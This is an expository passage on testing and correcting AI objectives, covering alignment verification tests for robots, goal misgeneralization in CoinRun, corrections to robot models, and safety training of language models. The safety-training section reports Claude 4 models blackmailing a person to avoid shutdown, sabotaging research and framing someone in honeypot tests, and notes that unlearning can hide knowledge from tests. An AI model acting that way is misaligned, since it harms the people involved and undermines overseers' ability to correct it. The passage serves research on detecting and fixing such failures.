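A grid of 64 cells with four actions in each gives up to 64 × 3 = 192 inequalities, many of which follow from others. For each inequality, a program can search for weights that violate it while satisfying all the rest. If no such weights exist, the inequality is redundant and the program drops it. Each search is a *linear programming* problem, which computers solve quickly even with many inequalities.

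With two weights, at most two inequalities remain, because a wedge has only two sides. With three or more weights, there is no such limit, because a cone can have any number of faces.

In the coffee example, with path length back at a weight of 1, the four scenes give these conditions:

| Scene | Path the person wants | Condition on the robot's weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detour | a + b > 2 |
| B | Straight | b − a < 2 |
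| Shifted | Detour | a > 2 |
| No laptop | Straight | b < 2 |

If neither weight can be negative, the last two conditions imply the first two, so a tester who checks the shifted scene and the empty table can skip scenes A and B.

One comparison is enough to tell a robot with weights (4, 0) from one with weights (0, 4). The two rank the paths in opposite orders in scene B. The shifted scene and the empty table also distinguish them, but scene A does not. Ruling out all wrong objectives is much harder than ruling out one, as the next table shows. It gives the share of misaligned robots that pass each test, first for robots whose weights could be any pair from 0 to 4, and then for those that already fit the correction in scene A.

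| Test | Any weights from 0 to 4 | Weights that fit scene A |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 83% | 100% |
| Scene B | 83% | 80% |
| Scenes A and B | 67% | 80% |
| Shifted scene | 33% | 40% |
| No laptop | 33% | 20% |
| Shifted scene and no laptop | 0% | 0% |

An aligned robot passes all of these tests. The false-positive rates depend on which robots are tested, so a rate measured on randomly generated objectives may not hold for robots that have been through the same corrections. For those robots, the most informative single scene is the empty table, even though it doesn't look dangerous.

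### What each kind of question can prove

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester can use any of four kinds of question to verify exact alignment if the robot is *rational* (it always acts optimally under its own reward) and shares the person's linear features.

- **Weights.** The tester reads the robot's weights and checks the inequalities. One question is enough.
- **Reward samples.** The tester asks how much reward the robot assigns to particular states. With four features, four states with sufficiently different feature values give four equations, which determine the four weights.
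- **Values.** The tester asks how much total reward the robot expects from a state, or from an action in that state. Subtracting the discounted value of what comes next leaves the immediate reward. If an action is worth 5, the next state is worth 4 and the discount factor is 0.9, the immediate reward is 5 − 3.6 = 1.4. The tester can then solve for the weights as before, but has to know how actions lead from one state to the next.
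- **Trajectory preferences.** The tester asks which of two trajectories the robot ranks higher. Each answer places the weights on one side of a boundary, so the tester needs one well-chosen pair for each inequality that survived. The robot also has to say when it is indifferent, since a tie is a failure.

Questions about actions alone cannot establish exact alignment. A robot with a = 2 and b = 0 scores both paths in the shifted scene 12, so it may take the detour when the tester asks and the straight path later. A robot whose weights are all zero has about a one in a million chance of passing ten such questions if it picks at random among four actions, but it could pass every time if it breaks ties by a fixed rule that happens to match the answers.

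An action is also harder to interpret than a preference between two complete paths. When a robot chooses a first step, it takes into account what it plans to do afterward, and its plan may differ from the person's. A tester who sees a good first step therefore doesn't learn why the robot chose it. Asking the robot for its action in every state would reveal its whole policy in this one environment, if it always chooses the same action in a given state, but the test would no longer be short.

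Action questions remain useful because any robot can answer them, even one whose reward nobody can read. Brown and colleagues developed exact and heuristic tests and tried them in a wide range of *gridworlds* (small worlds made of square cells) and in a simulated driving task with continuous movement. They also considered people who can judge behavior but cannot write down their reward. The tester then has to build the answer key from those judgments, and a mistaken judgment can make the test fail good robots or pass bad ones.

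Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022), in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, rebuilt the gridworld tests from scratch and added more actions and rewards that depend nonlinearly on the features. *[Re] Value Alignment Verification* reports high accuracy, with few false positives or false negatives, across the algorithms and heuristics. This independent check makes it less likely that the original results came from a quirk of the code, but it doesn't extend them to real robots, whose states nobody can list.

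### Two environments that cover infinitely many

A robot that passes a test in four coffee scenes may still fail in a fifth. For example, a robot with a = 3 and b = 0 passes all four but refuses a detour of 3.5 extra units that the person would accept.

Brown and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a test with a fixed number of questions can verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. Two environments are enough if the tester can build them freely. In the coffee robot example, each environment has two tables, one with a laptop under the straight path but away from the center, and the other empty.

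| Environment | Extra length to avoid the laptop | Extra length to avoid the empty center | Right choice at both tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.9 | −0.1 | Go around |
| Second | 4.1 | 0.1 | Go straight |

A robot that makes all four choices correctly must have a between 3.9 and 4.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. Its regret is then at most 0.2 in any room where a path crosses the laptop and the center at most once each, however long the paths are. By visiting two rooms, the tester has therefore bounded the robot's regret in infinitely many.

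The same idea works with the gambles from Amin and Singh's experiments instead of path lengths. Suppose the worst state is worth 0 to the person, the best is worth 1, and another is worth 0.6. In that third state, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability 0.61 in one environment and 0.59 in the other, and otherwise to the worst. An aligned robot takes the first gamble and refuses the second. One environment can include a gamble for every state. A tester needs fewer environments than Amin and Singh's experimenter, who had to search for each value, because the tester already knows the values and only has to check them.

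If the robot passes with a margin of ε on either side, its regret in any environment made from those states is at most

2ε / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the robot loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10. Shared linear features extend the result to new states, because the weights also determine the reward there.

To be exactly aligned in every possible room, the coffee robot would need a to be exactly 4. Watching its choices cannot confirm this, because a robot with a = 4.0001 makes the same choices except in rooms where the detour is almost exactly 4 units longer. The tester would have to read the weights or ask the robot whether it is indifferent. Asking about indifference also detects the all-zero robot, which could otherwise pass in both environments by luck.

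### What remains with a neural reward

The assumption of rationality usually fails for a robot whose reward is a neural network, because training rarely finds the best policy. A test of actions would have passed the PointMaze policies that did well despite their faulty rewards. A tester can avoid this problem by scoring trajectories directly with the reward network, without using the policy.

The assumption of shared linear features is harder to replace. Four reward samples determine four weights, but two networks with thousands of parameters can agree on those samples and thousands more and still differ elsewhere. Treating the network's last layer as a list of features, since the final score is often a weighted sum of them, would not solve this, because they are the robot's features and the person has no weights for them to check the answers against. If the network does not register phones,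 a test without phones will not reveal the omission.

Testers still have some freedom to build environments, because a simulator can show the network almost any scene. However, the network's scores in bizarre scenes can be arbitrary, as with the impossible jumps in EPIC, so a failure there may have no bearing on the robot's work.

If the network ranks a path that passes over the laptop above one that the person prefers, that answer still proves its reward wrong about that pair of trajectories. Without further assumptions, however, right answers no longer prove anything about other pairs. They give only statistical evidence, as clean rollouts on held-out scenes do. The proof for linear rewards made a short test possible because a few answers determined all the others.

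### Tests that explain or repair the reward

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) point out in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations* that the earlier test can detect a wrong reward but not correct it. Their example is a self-driving car that has seen drivers stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs. The demonstrations, none of which included a dog alone, fit both a reward for stopping only when a pedestrian has dogs and a reward for stopping for pedestrians or dogs.

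The person asks the car to explain its reward in the familiar scene, and the car reports the reward and how much each feature contributed to it. If the dogs contributed little, the person can foresee that the car may not stop for a dog by itself, and rejects the explanation. The car then presents explanations from other rewards that fit the demonstrations, the person picks the one closest to what they meant, and the car updates its beliefs. They repeat this until the person has approved the explanation for every test state. The method also works with nonlinear rewards, and Mahmud and colleagues report that it learned and generalized well in five domains.

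An explanation can thus reveal a future error in a scene where the robot already behaves correctly, while watching the car stop could not. The person still has to choose revealing states and understand the explanations. The test states also become inspected cases, so an independent check would need new states.

In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the robot keeps a probability distribution over rewards and uses it to calculate a probable upper bound on its regret. It stops asking for demonstrations once that bound is low enough. For example, if all weights from 0 to 4 remain equally likely after the correction in scene A, a coffee robot that plans to go straight in scene B would calculate a 95 percent probability that its regret there is at most 0.82. In the paper's user study, robots reached the performance people wanted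 without needing too many demonstrations or perfect ones. However, a robot without a phone feature would calculate an equally low bound for a table with a phone on it.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies a similar approach to language models, inferring a distribution over possible objectives from demonstrations so that safety teams can audit them. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) gives guarantees for a system that must satisfy many *proxies*, or stand-ins for what people want. For one closely related method, it notes that the guarantee covers only the proxies in the data.

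Researchers who know about these tests may still compare behavior instead. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) discusses the driving-test proposal but checks its own navigation policy by measuring the *Hausdorff distance* between the robot's path and the one a person demonstrated. This is the greatest distance from any point on either path to the other path. For the coffee robot in scene A, it would be zero for both (4, 0) and (0, 4), since both follow the same detour.

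## Corrections to neural networks with no separate reward function

Suppose that a single neural network controls the coffee arm. It takes in camera images and an instruction and puts out movements, and it learned to do this by imitating recorded demonstrations. It contains no weights a and b that anyone could read, adjust or optimize again. After the person pushes the arm onto the detour in scene A, engineers can train the network further on the corrected path or attach some extra control from outside. If the arm then takes the detour by itself, an observer can describe it as acting on a = 4 and b = 0, as acting on a = 0 and b = 4, or as repeating a memorized route. Large language models raise the same problem. Their developers may have used a reward during training, but the finished network produces text without calculating it. (The neural reward functions in earlier sections were hard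 to read, but people could at least use them to score a path.)

The objective of such a network must be inferred from its behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the reward that a network appears to maximize its *behavioral objective*. They infer it with Bayes' rule, as robots do when they infer what people want, but they also allow for the possibility that the network is a *device*, a fixed rule for choosing actions without a goal. They count the network as goal-directed if its observed trajectories are more probable assuming it has a goal than assuming it is a device. In a small grid where they could calculate both probabilities, a policy that kept walking to the goal's old position had a probability above 99.9 percent of being goal-directed. The probability was 7 percent for a policy that had memorized one path and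 got stuck when its starting point changed. This calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments grow, so people who work with large networks have to guess the objective from a limited number of tests.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on many varied, computer-generated levels. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward matched the goal the researchers intended. However, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so running to the end earned just as much as looking for the coin. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end.

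This is the best-known example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. Measuring the distance between the training reward and the intended reward would not have revealed the error, because the two were the same.

A success rate can also make the error look like partial success. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent, and the difference may only reflect that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues likewise worked out how often an agent that cannot see the coin would run into it by accident.

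The agent went for the coin far more often in the test when the coin was in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent then handled coins placed anywhere. The 2023 follow-up corrected the goal by letting the agent continue to learn in the new levels with no information about what earned points there.

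It is hard to know in advance how much variety is enough. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within larger and larger regions around the corner. The agent kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always there. This is probably because an agent that heads for the corner still ends up near the cheese, so it loses little reward by pursuing the wrong goal. For the coffee arm, a few scenes with the laptop at the edge of the table would probably teach the network more than scenes with the laptop a few centimeters from the center.

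An agent can also learn to treat a useful step toward the right goal as a goal in itself. In another game, the agent earned points for opening chests and needed a key for each. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

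### Corrections to robot foundation models

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. People usually correct one by taking control of the robot when it is about to fail, recording what they do, and fine-tuning the network on the recordings. The network therefore learns to associate the correction with the camera images from that time.

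Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIERECOVER*, leave the network unchanged and build a small cost function next to it. The person takes over, fixes the problem and describes the correction in words, such as "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A second model, which can interpret images and text, locates the objects involved and writes a short program:

cost = gate × (correction term + λ · task term)

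The gate is 1 when the correction applies and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures how bad the situation is, the task term rewards progress, and λ balances the two. The system sets a threshold at the lowest score that occurred just before the person took over while the gate was 1. It then checks that the program scores the person's correction lower than the behavior before it, and that this earlier behavior would have crossed the threshold before the takeover. If either check fails, the second model revises the program. When a later situation crosses the threshold, the network proposes several short sequences of movements, the system predicts the result of each, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost.

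In one experiment, researchers used a single correction, about not hitting the steam handle of a coffee machine, to make a program that detects and prevents such collisions. They then steered the robot toward the handle by remote control in ten new scenes, and the program prevented the collision every time. With only ten trials, a failure rate of up to 26 percent is still plausible. Because the researchers caused each near-collision themselves, the trials also did not show how often the program would interfere when nothing was wrong.

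A longer comparison used a coffee mug task in 25 scenes that the researchers had kept out of the corrections. After eight corrections, the new method succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for fine-tuning. The paper is inconsistent about whether fine-tuning had the same number of corrections at that point or three times as many. Across the three simulated tasks, fine-tuning clearly helped when the robot started from the same position as in the corrections, but not when objects or scenes changed. In simulation, the system predicted the results of the robot's movements with the simulator's own physics, an advantage that a real robot lacks. On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, the new method completed an average of 61.0 percent of each task, compared with 35.1 percent for the next-best method.

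Whether the second model writes the right program depends heavily on what the person says. Suppose someone corrects the coffee arm in scene A and the second model writes a program that penalizes closeness to the center of the table. The score is high before the takeover and low after it, so the program passes both checks, but the robot will then carry coffee over a laptop at the table's edge. If the person says "keep the coffee away from the laptop", the second model is more likely to write a program that penalizes closeness to the laptop. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that their checks test only whether a program fits the recorded corrections and cannot guarantee that it captures what the person meant.

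*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a much narrower use of words. After watching a failure, a person writes one sentence, such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model translates it into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds a matching small push to the network's movements. The network is otherwise unchanged and finishes the task alone.

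To find out which failures such a sentence can correct, the researchers sorted the failures of two robot models on 90 simulated tasks. In nearly half of the failing instructions, the robot misunderstood the task, for example by taking the wrong one of several identical bowls. In about a quarter it picked the wrong kind of object, and in about 6 percent it stopped after the first step. In the remaining 22 to 23 percent it aimed for the right target but missed slightly, the only kind of error that a push can fix.

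The results on a real arm followed this division. After the researchers moved the robot's base, it succeeded in 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place a familiar object. With a one-sentence correction for each failing series of ten attempts, it succeeded in all 30, as it did in a second condition with a familiar object. With a new object, corrections raised its successes from 2 to 24 of 30. The robot failed in all 30 attempts at folding a shirt and stacking boxes, both with and without a correction.

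Reusing a correction can also spoil attempts that would have gone well. If a share p of attempts fail, the correction rescues a share ρ of those and ruins a share β of the others, then the success rate changes by

p · ρ − (1 − p) · β

In a simulated task with a microwave, the robot failed in 9 of 50 attempts. The correction turned 5 of those failures into successes but also turned 8 of the 41 successes into failures, a net loss of three successes. Someone who looked only at the failed attempts would have seen the correction work in more than half of them.

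Kwon and colleagues state that their system learns nothing. It replays the push as the person gave it, and every new task or change of setup needs another sentence. Like the stored detour in the coffee example, the push is not tied to any object, so if the laptop moved, the arm would still make the same extra movement at the same second.

### Safety training and the situations it covers

Developers of language models mostly correct them with further training, and they also face the question of where the new behavior will appear. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with one failure in its Claude models. The company had tested models in *honeypots*, fictional situations that offer a tempting chance to misbehave. In one, an AI agent reading company email learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair.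 Claude 4 models in this situation sometimes blackmailed that person.

The researchers trace this to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. That had been enough for models that people mostly used for chatting, but in the honeypots the model worked as an agent that could send emails and take other actions. The researchers think that in unfamiliar situations like these, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, which includes many stories about badly behaved AIs.

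The researchers first generated thousands of situations similar to the honeypots, kept the responses in which the model did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They then tried responses that explained the ethical considerations, and finally a different kind of situation, in which a user faces a dilemma and asks the model for advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over three honeypots about blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

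| Training data | Size in tokens (pieces of words) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users with a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behavior alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test. Comparing the second and third rows gives the clearest evidence that teaching reasons helps, because both datasets used the same kind of situation and the model behaved well in both. The results were similar when the researchers cut the datasets to the same number of examples and repeated some of the measurements.

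The last row matters more for whether a fix spreads. In the advice data, the AI itself is never tempted, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that imitated the test. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall in a separate, automated audit of many kinds of misbehavior. Training on situations like the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but not the rate of misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, shows the same pattern. After training on imitation honeypots, its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

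Kutasov and colleagues also point out that after a model is trained on cases like the test, the test no longer detects the problem, even though the problem remains. In the terms used for robots, the honeypots had become inspected cases, so the developers needed new honeypots.

The advice data differ from the imitation honeypots in topic as well as reasoning, and the model rewrote each answer in another pass to fit Claude's *constitution*, a document in which Anthropic sets out how the model should behave and why. Without that rewriting, misbehavior was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent, so advice about dilemmas had little effect unless the answers were good. The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, these cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about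 blackmail, and the benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. Honeypot scores also improved faster when ordinary chat exercises included descriptions of tools that the model never needed.

In another experiment, described in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed a written specification of their values, then gave them identical training in good behavior. The models generalized to different values depending on which specification the documents had described, so the demonstrations alone did not determine the values. The documents had the same role as a designer's prior in the coffee example, where the correction in scene A fits two objectives and a prior is needed to choose between them.

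Corrections can carry over well to new cases when the failure is clearly defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and complying with prompts meant to get around safety rules. The agents worked on several tests of each failure at once while preserving general ability. Their best methods also reduced the failures on a test not used to develop them, in models up to 4.7 times larger, and in audits that used longer simulated conversations. The agents did better than 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real use, and that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive training on other tasks.

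A behavior can also disappear from tests while its source stays in the network. *Unlearning* is training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined the insides of models that had apparently forgotten facts useful for cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods it covered seemed to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. If so, a wrong answer on a test is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

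Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic increasingly needs its research on the inner workings of models to explain misbehavior, catch it during training and use, and predict how training will shape a model's alignment. Lindsey also reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who judge a correction by a model's answers and written reasoning may therefore see less of what matters, which is one reason the team now works on tools that inspect the network directly.

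### When a fix spreads

Many failures can have a single cause, such as safety training that never included tools, while others have little in common. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, studied how whether failures share a cause affects edits made from a single failure. A small language model answered 180 questions by following written instructions. It then saw one of its failures, drawn at random, and the correct answer, and rewrote the instructions.

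One version of the experiment started from sensible instructions, so the failures were the model's ordinary mistakes. The other added three bad rules, such as rounding results to the nearest ten. Two of these rules caused most of the failures.

| Average per edit | Sensible instructions | With bad rules added |
|---|---|---|
| Failures before the edit | 37 | 84 |
| Failures repaired | 10 | 21 |
| Correct answers broken | 44 | 11 |
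| Change in score, in percentage points | −19.0 | +5.4 |

In both versions, the edit repaired the failure it was based on more often than other failures. With the sensible instructions, it repaired that failure 52 percent of the time and other failures 27 percent of the time. Someone who checked only the question that produced the failure would often have approved an edit that made the model much worse. With the bad rules, the edit also helped with other questions of the same type.

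The formula for the microwave task explains the difference. If a share π of the failures have the cause that the edit repairs, and removing the cause fixes each of them with probability s, then ρ = s · π. Suppose a model fails 40 of 200 tasks and an edit breaks 5 percent of the 160 correct answers, or eight. If the cause affects one failure and the edit fixes it, the model loses seven correct answers overall. If the cause affects 20 failures and the edit fixes them all, the model gains twelve. At this rate, a cause has to account for more than a fifth of the failures for its removal to produce a net gain.

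The damage depends on which instructions the edit can change. More than half of the broken answers in the first version were wrong only in form, often because the edit had changed a line about answer length and format. In a second study, the model could not edit that line, and edits to sensible instructions then lowered scores by at most about one point. Gains again came mainly from removing the bad rule.

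Failures can share a cause even when experimenters haven't planted one. The second study also included an agent that answered questions about a shop by writing short programs. It regularly passed dates in the wrong format and compared dollars with cents. Showing it one such failure raised its score on new questions by 9.8 points, provided that the experimenters also told it which part of its code or instructions to change. In a related version with planted bugs, showing the agent a different failure of the same type helped as much as showing it the failure to be repaired, while a failure of another type helped much less.

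A shared cause does not help if the editor misreads the failure. One of the bad rules was to write counts in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". In half of these cases, the model's explanation was that it had not followed the rule closely enough, even though it had seen the correct answer. None of the 12 edits removed the problem, and two stated the rule more firmly. The coffee arm makes a similar mistake when it attributes its error to the center of the table.

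These experiments used small models, and the two starting points differed in more than the presence of a shared cause, so the experiments do not isolate its effect. The robot results are consistent with them, however. Kwon and colleagues rescued nine of ten failures on a task where the robot failed in a similar way each time, and did worst on a task where it failed differently each time.

An editor can also learn which kinds of edit are likely to carry over to other cases. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write patches for the software around another AI agent. A patch might add guidance before a decision, block an invalid action or help the agent recover when it is stuck. During training, the researchers installed each patch and ran the agent again on the whole batch of tasks, including those it had already solved. They rewarded the editor based on the change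 in performance, so a patch that fixed some tasks but broke others earned little reward.

They then showed the trained editor ten failures from each of three benchmarks (shopping on a website, household chores in a text game, and database queries) and applied its patches to the other 1,270 tasks. The success rate rose by 8.9 points on average. Patches written from the same failures by two much larger models without this training lowered it by 4.3 and 0.4 points. Ten failures per benchmark were enough, but the editor had already been trained on about 1,500 batches of failures. The new tasks also came from the same three benchmarks, so the result shows that the patches helped on new tasks of a familiar kind.

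### Many habits or one objective

A network may have no objective for a fix to reach. It may instead hold many habits, each tied to a context. The CoinRun agent gives some support for this, because two parts of its network learned different substitutes for the coin. The *actor* chose the agent's movements, and the *critic* estimated how many points lay ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates next to the wall at the end of the level, and the sight of the coin made no noticeable difference to them. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. An agent acting on the critic's estimates would have stayed beside the wall, but this agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it reached it.

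Language models also change their behavior in response to details that shouldn't matter. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A correction that depended on the name would be a habit. Kutasov and colleagues also found that some models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

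The coffee scenes show how one might tell the two apart. The four scenes (A, B, the shifted scene and the empty table) have two paths each, so there are 16 possible patterns of choices, and only seven fit some pair of penalties a and b. A network might take the detour in the shifted scene, where only the laptop is under the straight path, but go straight in scene A, where both the laptop and the center are. No pair of penalties fits that pattern, so a tester who saw it would have no reason to ask whether a is too low.

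But some more complicated reward would fit even that pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that any behavior is optimal under a reward that gives a point for each action taken. Speaking of a network's objective is useful only if a fairly simple one predicts what the network will do in new scenes. By that standard, the CoinRun agent's movements had an objective, because "go right" predicted its behavior in levels it had never seen, even that it would run through the wall. Advice about other people's dilemmas also changed what Claude did when it was under pressure itself, which is hard to explain if each situation has a separate habit.

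The two readings call for different corrections and different tests. With a shared objective, a single correction, right or mistaken, can change behavior in many scenes. Raising a fixes both scene A and the shifted scene, while raising b spoils the arm's behavior on the empty table. With separate habits, a correction in scene A would leave behavior on the empty table unchanged, and the shifted scene would need its own correction. A tester who does not know which reading is more accurate should vary the context as well as the task, for example by presenting the same temptation in a chat and in a job with tools, under the model's usual name and under another. If the results change together across contexts, a few contexts give evidence about the rest. If they don't, a clean result with the usual name and no tools is weak evidence of what the model will do as an agent with access to email.
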